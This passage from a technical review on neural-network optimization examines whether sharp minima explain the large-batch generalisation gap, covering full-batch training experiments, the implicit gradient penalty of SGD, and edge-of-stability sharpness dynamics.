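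In tests on six combinations of network and image dataset, this measure correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the other measures did. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues plotted the order α that gave the highest correlation, which makes the measure look better, although they also tuned the two main alternatives. Their rule for choosing between orders above and below 1, based on the shape of the spectrum, agreed with the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

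Even if the correlations hold up, they give little support to the sharp-minima explanation, which attributes higher test error to how steeply the loss rises around a minimum. Rényi sharpness doesn't measure that steepness. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 1,000 leaves Rényi sharpness unchanged, while the rise in loss from a small displacement becomes 1,000 times larger.

Cheng and colleagues still measured steepness, but farther from the minimum. They paired several measures of sharpness with measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights. Whenever one network was both flatter and simpler than another, they checked whether its generalisation gap was larger. For VGG13, a network without batch normalization, the gap was larger in 59.0 per cent of such cases when they used the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, and in 5.6 per cent when they used the loss after changing the weights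 by up to half their size.

The loss around a solution therefore helps predict test error, but in this network the curvature at the minimum itself helped little. The improvement was also not universal. In a Wide-ResNet without batch normalization, even combining these larger changes with the most reliable complexity measure failed in about 31 per cent of cases.

Training networks to find flat minima comes closer to a causal test than measuring correlations does. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the highest loss in a neighborhood of the weights, using a fast approximation of the search that Keskar and colleagues had thought would take too much computation. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 81.47 to 83.55 per cent. But SAM changes the whole course of training, and penalizing a quantity can improve test accuracy even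 if that quantity doesn't predict it well. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which often improves test accuracy although rescaling can change the size of the weights without changing the network's function.

### Batch size compared with seeds and optimizers

Balsubramani's October 2026 experiments are especially useful because they vary batch size, random seed and optimizer in separate comparisons. Balsubramani trained ResNet-20, which has about 272,000 weights, and larger Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10. The table gives the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the generalisation gap at the end of training.

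| Networks | Sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, batch of 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-20, batch of 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4, batch of 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4, batch of 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |
| Wide-ResNets, SGD with momentum or Adam | 9 to 103 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| Wide-ResNets, Lion | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.52 to 0.58 |

The larger batch gave a sharper solution and a wider gap in both networks. In the Wide-ResNet, the training losses were within about 12 per cent of one another on average, so the difference did not arise from some runs fitting the data much more closely. This agrees with the 2016 result, but these runs measured the actual eigenvalue instead of the box measure. A batch of 8,192 is only about a sixth of the training set, so these runs are not full-batch training. The number of steps per epoch also falls as the batch grows, from more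 than 1,500 to six or seven on ResNet-20.

Balsubramani then trained ResNet-20 with 20 random seeds at a single batch size and found no correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap. This is weaker evidence against sharpness than it may seem, because the networks' results differed very little. The gap varied by only 2.5 per cent of its average, and the number of misclassified test images varied by about 16 in 10,000, less than chance alone would produce in a single network's score. Twenty runs are also too few to detect moderate correlations reliably.

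Sharpness is less able to explain the differences between optimizers. Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount in each step, produced by far the flattest networks but the widest gaps. It also fitted the training data most tightly, which alone can make a classifier look flat. If a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and the curvature with respect to the outputs is about 0.02. At a probability of 0.9999, both are about a hundred times smaller. Ranking these networks by sharpness gave nearly the same order as ranking them by training loss.

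In another comparison, Balsubramani trained ResNet-20 for 50 epochs with and without momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. Plain SGD, which has no momentum, gave the sharpest networks, with sharpness of 960 to 1,097 compared with 158 to 202. As their sharpness would suggest, these networks had higher test error, at 11.5 per cent compared with 9.1 to 9.2. But they also had the smallest generalisation gap, probably because they fitted the training data less well, which narrows the gap without improving accuracy on new images.

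Lion's test error was also no higher than Adam's, despite its much wider generalisation gap. Across optimizers on the Wide-ResNets, eight of nine correlations between curvature and test error had the expected sign, but all nine were too uncertain to rule out zero. The evidence linking sharpness to a wider generalisation gap is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to higher test error, and reporting only one of these measures can mislead readers.

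### Flat solutions from too few examples

In the remaining comparison, Fan and colleagues varied the amount of training data, using 1, 10 and 100 per cent of MNIST (600, 6,000 and 60,000 digits). The networks trained on the least data were the flattest. All three solutions had low loss on the smallest set, but training on that set alone never reached the sharp solution that did best on new digits.

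To estimate the size of the low-loss region around each solution, they measured how far they could move from the solution in 500 random directions before the training loss passed 0.1. This kind of estimate depends heavily on the longest distance. In the most extreme case, the network trained on only 60 digits also had more room by the average and the shortest distance. Networks trained on 60 digits got 67.5 per cent of test digits right, compared with 97.7 per cent for those trained on the full set.

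A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true boundary between two classes is at 0.3. With one training example at 0 and another at 1, the boundary with the most room on both sides is at 0.5, which puts 20 per cent of new inputs in the wrong class. The correct boundary has less room because it is closer to the example at 0. If we add examples at 0.25 and 0.4, a boundary at 0.5 puts the example at 0.4 in the wrong class, and the boundary with the most room that fits all four examples is at 0.325. With few examples, much of the room around a solution exists only because no examples were sampled there.

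When Fan and colleagues added mislabeled examples to the training set, the resulting solutions were sharp and generalized badly. Most sharp solutions are probably like this, and the good ones are hard to find without more data, so it does not follow that one should look for sharp solutions. With the training set held fixed, smaller batches gave larger regions and better accuracy, as they had in 2016.

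The experiment tests sparse data in the sense of thin coverage. Sharpness cannot explain why the networks did worse with less data, but it could still contribute to a difference between batch sizes at each amount of data. SAM improved accuracy most on a toy problem with few examples, two classes of points arranged in a spiral, which suggests that flatness may help more when data are scarce. But the SAM experiment compared two optimizers, not different batch sizes.

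Sharpness is a reasonable sign of a large-batch generalization gap when networks differ only in batch size. If the optimizer or training data also differ, the sharper network can have the lower test error. In some convex problems, sharp solutions generalize well and flat ones badly.

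## An image classifier trained on the whole dataset at every step

Even the large-batch runs of Keskar and colleagues had some sampling noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed it by training an image classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs at every step. Full-batch training was at first about 20 percentage points less accurate than SGD, but matched it after several changes.

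### Earlier repairs for large batches

Some of these changes go back to 2017, when researchers began to find ways to use larger batches without losing accuracy. *Train longer, generalize better* attributes the large-batch gap to the smaller number of steps. In one of its tests on CIFAR-10, the image network ResNet-44 reached 92.83 per cent accuracy with batches of 128 but only 86.10 per cent with batches of 4,096. The researchers then gave the large-batch runs a larger step size and as many steps as the small-batch runs. They also computed the averages used in batch normalization over groups of 128 photographs instead of the whole batch. Accuracy rose to 93.07 per cent. This closed the gap but saved no computation, because the same number of steps with batches 32 times larger takes 32 times as many epochs.

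Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, kept the number of epochs fixed and used a linear scaling rule, which multiplies the step size by k when the batch grows k times. They reasoned that k small steps add up to about one step k times as long if the gradient changes little along the way. The gradient changes quickly early in training, so they used a warm-up that gradually raised the step size over the first five epochs. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with batches of 8,192 had an error rate of 23.74 per cent, compared with 23.60 per cent for batches of 256. The error rose for batches larger than 8,192, which is less than 1 per cent of ImageNet's training set.

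In the largest of these studies, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) attributed much of the disagreement about batch size to uneven tuning. They trained 168,160 networks, tuning the step size and momentum separately for each batch size, and found no evidence that larger batches necessarily give worse results on new data. Small batches did better when the number of epochs was fixed, because they allow more steps, and large batches did better when the number of steps was fixed, because they cover more examples. Neither the linear rule nor a square-root rule consistently predicted the best step size. On ImageNet, the largest batches also needed label smoothing, which trains a network to give slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing made no apparent difference with small batches.

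Shallue and colleagues also raised a problem with the 2016 experiments by Keskar and colleagues, who had presumably computed the batch normalization averages over the whole batch. If so, changing the batch size also changed the function that training minimized, which might explain part of the gap in those experiments.

### From 75 to 94 per cent

Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with momentum in both the SGD and the full-batch runs. Batch normalization always used groups of 128 photographs. In the full-batch runs these groups never changed, so they added no randomness. The first experiments augmented the photographs with random flips and crops.

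The table shows the results after each change. Each full-batch row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | Steps | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new step sizes | 3,000 | 0.0353 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty on blocks of 128, doubled step size | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
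| Gradient penalty on blocks of 32, doubled step size | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

With SGD's settings, the full-batch run took only 300 steps in 300 epochs. Its training loss was still about 300 times SGD's, so its poor accuracy is weak evidence about generalization.

For the longer runs, the step size rose to 0.4 over the first 400 steps and then fell to about 0.1. The linear scaling rule would have given a step size of 39. Even at 0.4, training was unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss.

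Geiping and colleagues reduced the damage from these spikes by clipping the gradient. Whenever it was longer than 0.25, they shortened it to 0.25 without changing its direction, which meant taking smaller steps where the loss was steep. The training loss then matched SGD's, and accuracy came within 1.85 points of SGD's. Roughly nine tenths of the original gap had therefore come from training that was too short or too unstable. The exact share depends on the order in which the changes are added, since a run with the penalty but no clipping reached 91.08 per cent.

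The remaining 1.85 points are a large-batch gap in the strict sense, because both networks fitted the training photographs about equally well.

### Where the gradient penalty comes from

To close this last gap, Geiping and colleagues used a result from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021). For small step sizes, SGD behaves on average like descent with infinitely small steps on the original loss plus a small penalty on the length of the mini-batch gradients.

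The simplest case has two mini-batches per epoch, with losses L₁ and L₂, so that the full loss is L = (L₁ + L₂)/2. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting weights w, and H₁ and H₂ their Hessians. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁. At the new position the gradient of L₂ is no longer g₂ but about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both steps the weights are therefore at about

w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

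Taking the mini-batches in the opposite order changes the last term to η²H₁g₂. The average of the two is

½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = ½η²∇(g₁·g₂).

On average, then, SGD drifts towards weights at which the gradients of the two mini-batches agree.

Infinitely small steps down L, with the same total step size of 2η, lead instead to about

w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²∇‖g‖²,

where g = (g₁ + g₂)/2 is the full gradient. Since 4‖g‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2g₁·g₂, the SGD position minus this one is

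−¼η²∇(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

Adding (η/8)(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²) to the loss would produce the same displacement over a total step size of 2η. This is η/4 times the mean squared length of the two gradients. Smith and colleagues proved the general version for m mini-batches, in which SGD follows the modified loss

L(w) + (η/4) × (1/m) Σ‖gₖ‖².

The mean squared length has two parts:

(1/m) Σ‖gₖ‖² = ‖g‖² + (1/m) Σ‖gₖ − g‖².

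The first part, the squared length of the full gradient, remains in full-batch training. Barrett and Dherin (*Implicit Gradient Regularization*, 2020) had already derived it and found that it favors flat minima. The second part measures how much the mini-batch gradients differ, and it is zero when the only batch is the whole dataset. For example, if two mini-batches have gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight, the mean square is 5, of which 1 belongs to the first part and 4 to the second. If the gradients are 2 and −2, they cancel, so full-batch training has no penalty for that weight, while the SGD penalty is 4η/4 = η.

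At an interpolating solution, every example's gradient is zero, so both parts of the penalty are zero. The penalty is therefore the same at all such solutions, although it can affect which one training reaches.

For batches much smaller than the dataset, the second part is proportional to η/b, where b is the batch size. This gives the linear scaling rule another justification, since raising η and b in proportion leaves that part unchanged. But as the batch approaches the full dataset, that part shrinks to zero whatever the step size. Smith and colleagues expected the scaling rule to fail for very large batches.

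The derivation assumes that the total step size in an epoch, mη, is small. With the SGD settings of Geiping and colleagues, mη peaks at about 39, so the formula is only a rough guide to real training, but it did well in experiments. Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a very small step size and added the penalty explicitly, which raised test accuracy. The coefficient that replaced η worked best at 1/64, which was also the best step size for ordinary SGD.

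To test whether the amount of noise could explain the benefit instead, they also split each SGD step into 16 smaller steps on the same mini-batch. For a given total step size, this leaves the noise about the same but cuts the penalty to a sixteenth. The best accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.8 per cent, so the ratio η/b is not enough to predict how well a network generalizes.

### Full-batch training with the penalty

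Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks and added η/4 times the mean squared length of the blocks' gradients to the loss. Each step still used every photograph. At the original step size, this penalty raised accuracy from 93.85 to 94.70 per cent with blocks of 128, and to 94.97 per cent with blocks of 32. Gradients vary more between smaller blocks, which makes the penalty stronger.

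Once the penalty was added, doubling the step size raised the accuracy of full-batch training to the level of SGD, whereas it had slightly lowered accuracy before. Adding the penalty to SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 per cent, as one would expect if SGD already had most of the penalty's benefit.

With the same settings, full-batch training beat SGD by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on three larger networks. On a fourth, VGG-16, it finished half a point behind even with adjusted clipping. Differences this small deserve some caution, because the test images seem to have been used for both the tuning and the final comparison.

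The random flips and crops were still a source of noise, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 89.17 per cent. SGD reached 84.32 per cent with its original settings and 90.07 per cent after they doubled its step size. They then made ten randomly altered copies of each photograph before training and kept them fixed. On these 500,000 images, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent in a single run and SGD averaged 95.20 per cent. Full-batch training was therefore almost as accurate as SGD, even with no deliberate randomness after the starting weights were drawn.

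### What small batches supply

These results rule out the strong claim that networks need sampling noise to generalize well, but they don't show that batch size is irrelevant. Geiping and colleagues closed the last 1.85 points of the gap only after adding a penalty computed from blocks of 32 or 128 photographs, which are mini-batches except that they aren't selected at random. SGD gets a similar effect without the extra computation. The full-batch recipe needed ten times as many passes through the data, and the penalty roughly doubled the work in each pass.

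Simple random noise was a poor substitute for mini-batch noise. Under SGD's original settings, adding random noise to the full gradient lowered accuracy from 75.42 to 61.41 per cent, and multiplying the gradient by random noise raised it only to 79.25 per cent. Mini-batch noise depends on how the gradients of individual examples differ, which neither method reproduces.

Sharpness may have been part of the problem, but the evidence is weak. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction around each solution. The low-loss region was narrow after plain full-batch training and wider after training with clipping and the penalty. But they did not report Hessian eigenvalues, and the plain full-batch network had barely learned its training set. The larger step size could also have lowered the sharpness by itself, since it lowers the stability limit.

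SAM, which seeks a flat solution more directly, reached an average of only 68.77 per cent when applied to the full-batch loss, compared with 87.36 per cent for longer training alone. Its results varied by about 18 points between runs, so the low average may reflect instability more than any fault in the idea. SAM is closely related to the gradient penalty when applied to each block separately, so flatness may have to hold for small groups of examples and not just for the average loss.

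### Newer experiments and theory

Recent work has extended the theory more than it has repeated the full-batch experiment. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) includes an 80-epoch full-batch run on CIFAR-10, in which the network classified only 36.7 per cent of its *training* images correctly. With one step per epoch, it failed to train, which is the same problem Geiping and colleagues started from.

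The paper's other runs are more informative because they all reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Test accuracy was 85.52 per cent with batches of 32 and 83.27 per cent with batches of 2,048. The larger batch was 64 times the size of the smaller one, but its step size was only 20 times as large, so η/b fell by about two thirds. A weaker penalty could therefore explain some of the difference in test accuracy, and so could the smaller number of steps.

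Other researchers have extended the analysis to momentum, which Smith and colleagues left out. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) and *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) both find one implicit penalty that exists even in full-batch training and another that comes from mini-batch noise. According to an earlier result cited in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a momentum of β multiplies the penalty by (1 + β)/(1 − β). At the usual value of 0.9, which Geiping and colleagues used, this is a factor of 19. Their explicit penalty used the coefficient for SGD without momentum, so although it worked well, it did not exactly match the implicit penalty in their SGD baseline.

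The choice of optimizer can also bias a comparison of batch sizes. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026), an image transformer did better with SGD at small batch sizes and with Adam at large ones, in both training loss and validation accuracy. A comparison that uses only SGD could therefore understate how well large batches can perform.

### A dense and balanced dataset

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in each class, and every photograph has a value for every pixel, so the dataset has no rare classes or features.

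The runs without random augmentation come closest to testing the claim about sparse data. Full-batch training was 0.90 points behind the retuned SGD with 50,000 distinct images and 0.09 points behind with 500,000. With fresh random changes in every epoch, the difference was 0.02 points. The gap widened as the number of distinct images fell, as the claim predicts. But the largest difference is less than twice the variation between runs, and only SGD had its step size retuned for the smallest dataset.

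The two parts of the penalty give a reason to expect full-batch and mini-batch training to differ on rare features. Suppose the word "zither" from the earlier example occurs in 20 of the 100 mini-batches in an epoch, with a gradient of 1 in each. The mean squared gradient along its weight is 0.2. The full gradient is also 0.2, so its square is 0.04, and full-batch training loses 80 per cent of the penalty. It loses almost none of the penalty for a common word whose gradient is nearly the same in every mini-batch.

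It is less clear whether this loss does any harm. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a network that learns to associate snow with dogs because its training photographs include huskies in snow, and suggests that SGD weakens this association whenever a mini-batch contains no such photograph. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mini-batches that do contain such photographs strengthen the association by more than a full-batch step of the same size would. To first order, the two effects cancel over an epoch. Any remaining benefit must come from the smaller second-order effects behind the penalty, and CIFAR-10 is poorly suited to detecting them.

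## How batch size sets the sharpness at which training settles

Geiping and colleagues closed the large-batch gap without measuring Hessian eigenvalues, so their experiments don't show how much batch size alone changes sharpness. Other researchers have since measured this and partly explained it. At a fixed step size, smaller batches usually give lower sharpness, but in some of the cleanest experiments the difference is less than 10 per cent.

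### Why the sharpness rises

With very small steps, the sharpness is far below the stability limit of 2/η and tends to keep rising during training, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. In one VGG network trained this way on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The rise was smaller in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. Cohen and colleagues did not know why it happens, and researchers are still studying the cause.

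To keep that VGG network's sharpness below the limit throughout training, GD would need a step size under 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps, but the limit was only 12.5. Because such small step sizes make training so slow, full-batch training nearly always reaches the limit in practice.

Cohen and colleagues examined that moment in a small fully connected network, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with η = 0.01 and therefore a limit of 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to overshoot back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably. The loss then spiked, but it came back down and training continued, with the sharpness staying close to 200. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing.

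### How the swings bring it down again

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explained why training recovers. The loss can be pictured as a valley whose walls get steeper along its length. If x is the distance from the valley floor and z is the position along the valley, the walls add about ½S(z)x² to the loss, where S(z) is the sharpness at z. The slope of this term along the valley is ½S′(z)x². Since x² is positive on both sides of the floor, every swing moves the weights towards where the valley's walls are gentler, and larger swings move them more.

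Two equations describe the cycle. Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, so that y is positive above the limit. Then each step gives approximately

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, which measures how strongly the sharpness depends on the weights. (This β is unrelated to momentum.) With η = 0.01 and a sharpness 5 above the limit, each swing is 5 per cent larger than the last, so the swings double in size in about 14 steps. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness is 5 below the limit, the swings shrink by 5 per cent per step, until they are small enough for the sharpness to rise again.

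Apart from these swings, GD moves as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved this for a single unstable direction, assuming progressive sharpening rather than deriving it. Real networks can be more complicated, since Cohen and colleagues saw the next few eigenvalues also rise to about 2/η. The basic cycle still seems right, and *Edge Flow* (2026) turns it into a continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillating sharpness.

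### What mini-batch noise changes

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* extends these equations to mini-batches. SGD adds a random push to each swing:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ,

where ζ is the part of the gradient noise that lies along the sharpest direction. Its average is zero and its variance is σ². If we square both sides and average, the noise adds η²σ² to the mean squared swing at every step:

mean x² ← (1 + ηy)² × mean x² + η²σ².

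At y = 0, exactly at the limit, the swings would therefore keep growing. Larger swings lower the sharpness, and it keeps falling until the damping removes as much as the noise adds. The second equation still requires the mean of x² to be 2α/β. Putting this into the first and dropping the very small term in y² gives y = −ηβσ²/(4α), so

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

Once training settles, the average squared swing is the same as it would be without noise. Noise supplies part of that swing, so instability has to produce less of it and training can settle at a lower sharpness. The gap below 2/η is larger when the noise is stronger or the sharpness is more sensitive to the weights, and smaller when progressive sharpening is stronger. Since σ² is roughly proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size, the gap should also be roughly proportional to 1/b. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) separately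 derives a similar result, in which the edge of stability is a resting point that mini-batch noise shifts downwards.

### Measured gaps

The formula was tested on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with plain SGD, a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01. The stability limit was again 200.

| Network | Batch size | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5,000 (full batch) | 207.8 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 | 207.4 |
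| Fully connected | 50 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 5,000 (full batch) | about 202 |
| Convolutional | 50 | about 131 |

A batch of 50 lowered the sharpness by 17 (8 per cent) in the fully connected network and by 71 (35 per cent) in the convolutional one. The drop may have been larger in the convolutional network because the noise along the sharpest direction was stronger there.

Across all the batch sizes, the gap fell as 1/b^1.27, somewhat faster than the 1/b that the formula predicts. Drawing batches without replacement from so few photographs explains a little of the difference, because it makes the noise fall faster than 1/b.

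The absolute size of the gap that the formula predicts remains untested. At the weights where the researchers measured α, it was often negative, which would put the sharpness above 2/η. But the theory defines α on a smooth path through the middle of the swings, and SGD is rarely on that path. The gap also doesn't simply grow with the step size, although the formula contains a factor of η. With a batch of 200, it was 4.27 at η = 0.005 and 2.29 at η = 0.02. This is consistent with the formula because α, β and σ² all depend on where training settles, so the batch and step sizes alone are not enough to predict the gap.

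### The curvature that a mini-batch meets

If SGD settles below 2/η, it may seem to have stopped short of the edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different kind of sharpness reaches the limit. For a mini-batch B with gradient g and Hessian H, they define

batch sharpness = mean of gᵀHg / mean of ‖g‖²,

with both means taken over random mini-batches. This is the curvature that a step meets on the loss of its own mini-batch. On a locally quadratic loss, the step changes that loss by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg. The average change is zero exactly when the batch sharpness equals 2/η.

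For example, take one weight w and two training examples with losses ½·10w² and ½·30w². The full loss has a curvature of 20. With batches of one, the gradients are 10w and 30w, and the batch sharpness is

(10 × 10² + 30 × 30²) / (10² + 30²) = 28.

The steeper of the two examples has the larger gradient, so it counts for more in the batch sharpness. If each batch contains one example and training holds the batch sharpness at a limit of 28, the ordinary sharpness is only 20. The two measures are equal when every batch contains both examples.

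Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near it in all of them, whatever the batch size. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower level for smaller batches. Ordinary sharpness cannot be what limits SGD, because when they cut the batch size mid-run, the loss spiked and the sharpness dropped even though it had been below 2/η all along.

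They also found that sharpness depends on the history of the run. After a cut in the step size, the sharpness rose again but settled lower than in a run that had used the smaller step size from the start.

Some of their results seem to conflict with the gap formula. They found no consistent power law linking the gap to batch size. They also added random noise to full-batch gradients in several ways, and the sharpness settled well below 2/η only if the noise came from reweighting the training examples, as mini-batches do. Noise that was equally strong in all directions did not have this effect, and neither did noise that was independent for each weight. According to the formula, only the variance along the sharpest direction should matter. Both of these kinds of noise can put less variance in that direction than real mini-batches do, so the experiment does not refute the formula. It does suggest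 that the formula is incomplete because it ignores how the curvature itself varies from batch to batch.

The measurements of batch sharpness do not fully agree either. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, batch sharpness was about 183 for a batch of 100, below the limit of 200 and the ordinary sharpness, which was also about 200. This may be because the paper defines batch sharpness differently. It averages the ratio gᵀHg/‖g‖² over mini-batches, which gives a batch with a tiny gradient as much weight as one with a large gradient. In the example with two curvatures, this definition gives 20 instead of 28.

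### Why the differences in 2016 were so much larger

In the new measurements, the full-batch solutions are 1.1 and 1.5 times as sharp as those trained with batches of 50. In Keskar and colleagues' experiments, the large-batch solutions were 9 to 223 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. Their large batches were a tenth of the dataset rather than all of it, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the fitted curve for the fully connected network puts the sharpness at that relative batch size within about one unit of GD's.

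Part of the difference must come from the box measure, which can combine the curvature of many directions and depends on the scale of the weights. In Balsubramani's runs, the largest eigenvalues were only 2.0 and 6.5 times as high with batches of 8,192 as with small ones. These were different networks, but the smaller ratios suggest that the box measure inflates the difference.

The loss function may matter even more. Keskar and colleagues used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class, whereas the networks in the table above used squared error. When the researchers behind the gap formula trained the same convolutional network with cross-entropy, its sharpness peaked at about 95 and then fell to about 15, far below the limit of 200. Batch size made no meaningful difference. Cohen and colleagues had attributed such late falls to the network's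 growing confidence. That confidence may also have made the networks trained with Lion look flat.

This suggests another explanation for the 2016 results. The small-batch runs took about 20 times as many steps per epoch on the photographs, so their networks may have ended up more confident, and the curvature much lower as a result. Keskar and colleagues did see the sharpness of small-batch runs decline late in training. Accuracies near 100 per cent for both batch sizes do not rule this out, because a network can become far more confident without getting more answers right.

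The optimizer complicates the comparison further. Keskar and colleagues used Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) explains that the limit for Adam applies to the curvature after each weight is rescaled by its step size. The ordinary sharpness therefore has no fixed ceiling at 2/η. Noisy gradients also shorten Adam's steps, which would allow more curvature with small batches, so this effect alone would not produce the 2016 result. Other optimizers can depart widely from the predicted limit even without noise. In *The Road Taken* (2026), full-batch training with AdaGrad, another adaptive method, settled at 1.42 times the predicted limit with a step size of 0.01 and at 21.07 times with 0.1.

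In full-batch training, even simple momentum at the usual value of 0.9 raises the sharpness limit from 2/η to 3.8/η. With mini-batches, the correction for momentum also depends on the batch size, according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026). Two batch sizes can therefore have different limits even at the same step size. Full-batch sharpness alone can also be misleading when training uses mini-batches, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026).

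Step size may also have contributed. If the step is small enough to keep a run below its limit, the self-stabilizing mechanism does not operate, and any difference in sharpness must come from something else. The mechanism is well supported for plain SGD with squared error, but it probably explains only a small part of the contrast that made sharp minima famous.

### Uneven label noise

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solved a case in which SGD can move towards sharper solutions, with sharpness measured mainly by the trace of the Hessian. The paper studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. The training labels had random errors that the network could not fit. Many settings of the weights then have the same lowest loss. For small step sizes, the gradient penalty from the previous section makes SGD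 settle at the one where gradients vary least between mini-batches.

A small case shows how low variation and flatness can come apart. Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs, each with variance 1, to two outputs. Input i passes through a first-layer weight pᵢ and a second-layer weight qᵢ, with pᵢqᵢ = 1, and the other weights are zero. The trace is

2(p₁² + p₂² + q₁² + q₂²).

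The flattest solution has all four weights equal to 1 and a trace of 8. If the label errors have standard deviation 1 on the first output and r on the second, the mean squared gradient of a single example is

(1 + r²)(p₁² + p₂²) + 2(q₁² + r²q₂²).

When r = 1, this is the same expression as the trace, so SGD is biased toward the flattest solution. When r = 10, it is biased toward the solution with p₁ = 0.38, q₁ = 2.67, p₂ = 1.19 and q₂ = 0.84. This solution has a lower mean squared gradient than the flattest one (313 instead of 404) but a higher trace (18.7 instead of 8). SGD shrinks p₁ because that weight also scales the noisy gradients of a connection from the first hidden unit to the second output, and q₁ has to grow to keep p₁q₁ at 1.

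In very deep networks, the same noise leads to a trace about three times the minimum. Xu and colleagues proved that training settles at the flattest solution only if the noise is equally strong on all outputs and uncorrelated between them. They showed that in some simple cases the largest eigenvalue also grows as the noise becomes more uneven.

Switching a linear network from SGD to GD in the middle of training stopped the sharpening, which is good evidence that mini-batch noise caused it. More uneven label noise also gave sharper solutions in ordinary fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Huang and Deng accept the result as an exception to SGD's usual tendency towards flatness.

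The theory behind this exception covers only small step sizes, not the edge of stability, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that large steps might suppress the sharpening. The exception also requires some error to remain at the end of training, because the penalty is the same at all interpolating solutions. But most of the networks in the 2016 experiments came close to fitting every label.

### Flatter than the starting point, or flatter than GD

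Xu and colleagues point out that whether sharpness rises or falls during training depends on where training started, so a fall does not by itself show that an algorithm favors flat minima, though papers often conclude this. In the example with r = 10, SGD favors a trace of 18.7, so a run that starts at 5 becomes sharper and one that starts at 40 becomes flatter. Rescaling the labels can also turn flattening into sharpening, because it changes the final sharpness but not the initial one.

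Full-batch training can seem to favor flat minima for the same reason. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a network of four numbers whose product should equal 1. Its flattest solution has a sharpness of 4. With η = 0.2, GD started from a wide range of points and ended with a sharpness between 9.9 and 10, just under the limit of 2/η = 10. Their proof covers starting points where the sharpness is above the limit, and from there it falls only as far as stability requires.

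It is fairer to start GD and SGD from the same weights and compare the sharpness at which each settles. Comparing average final sharpness across several random seeds, as the researchers behind the gap formula did, is nearly as good. One can also compare the result with the flattest solution that fits the data, but nobody knows how flat that solution is outside simple models.

### Fewer examples and rare classes

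None of these experiments deliberately varied the sparsity of the data, and they measured curvature rather than a large-batch gap in test accuracy. But they give some reason to doubt that sparsity must strengthen the link between batch size and sharpness. When Andreyev and Beneventano wanted the sharpness to start rising again in the middle of a run, they used 32,000 photographs because smaller sets were not complex enough. If sparse data makes the training set easier to fit, the sharpness may stop rising before it reaches the limit, leaving less sharpness for mini-batch noise to suppress.

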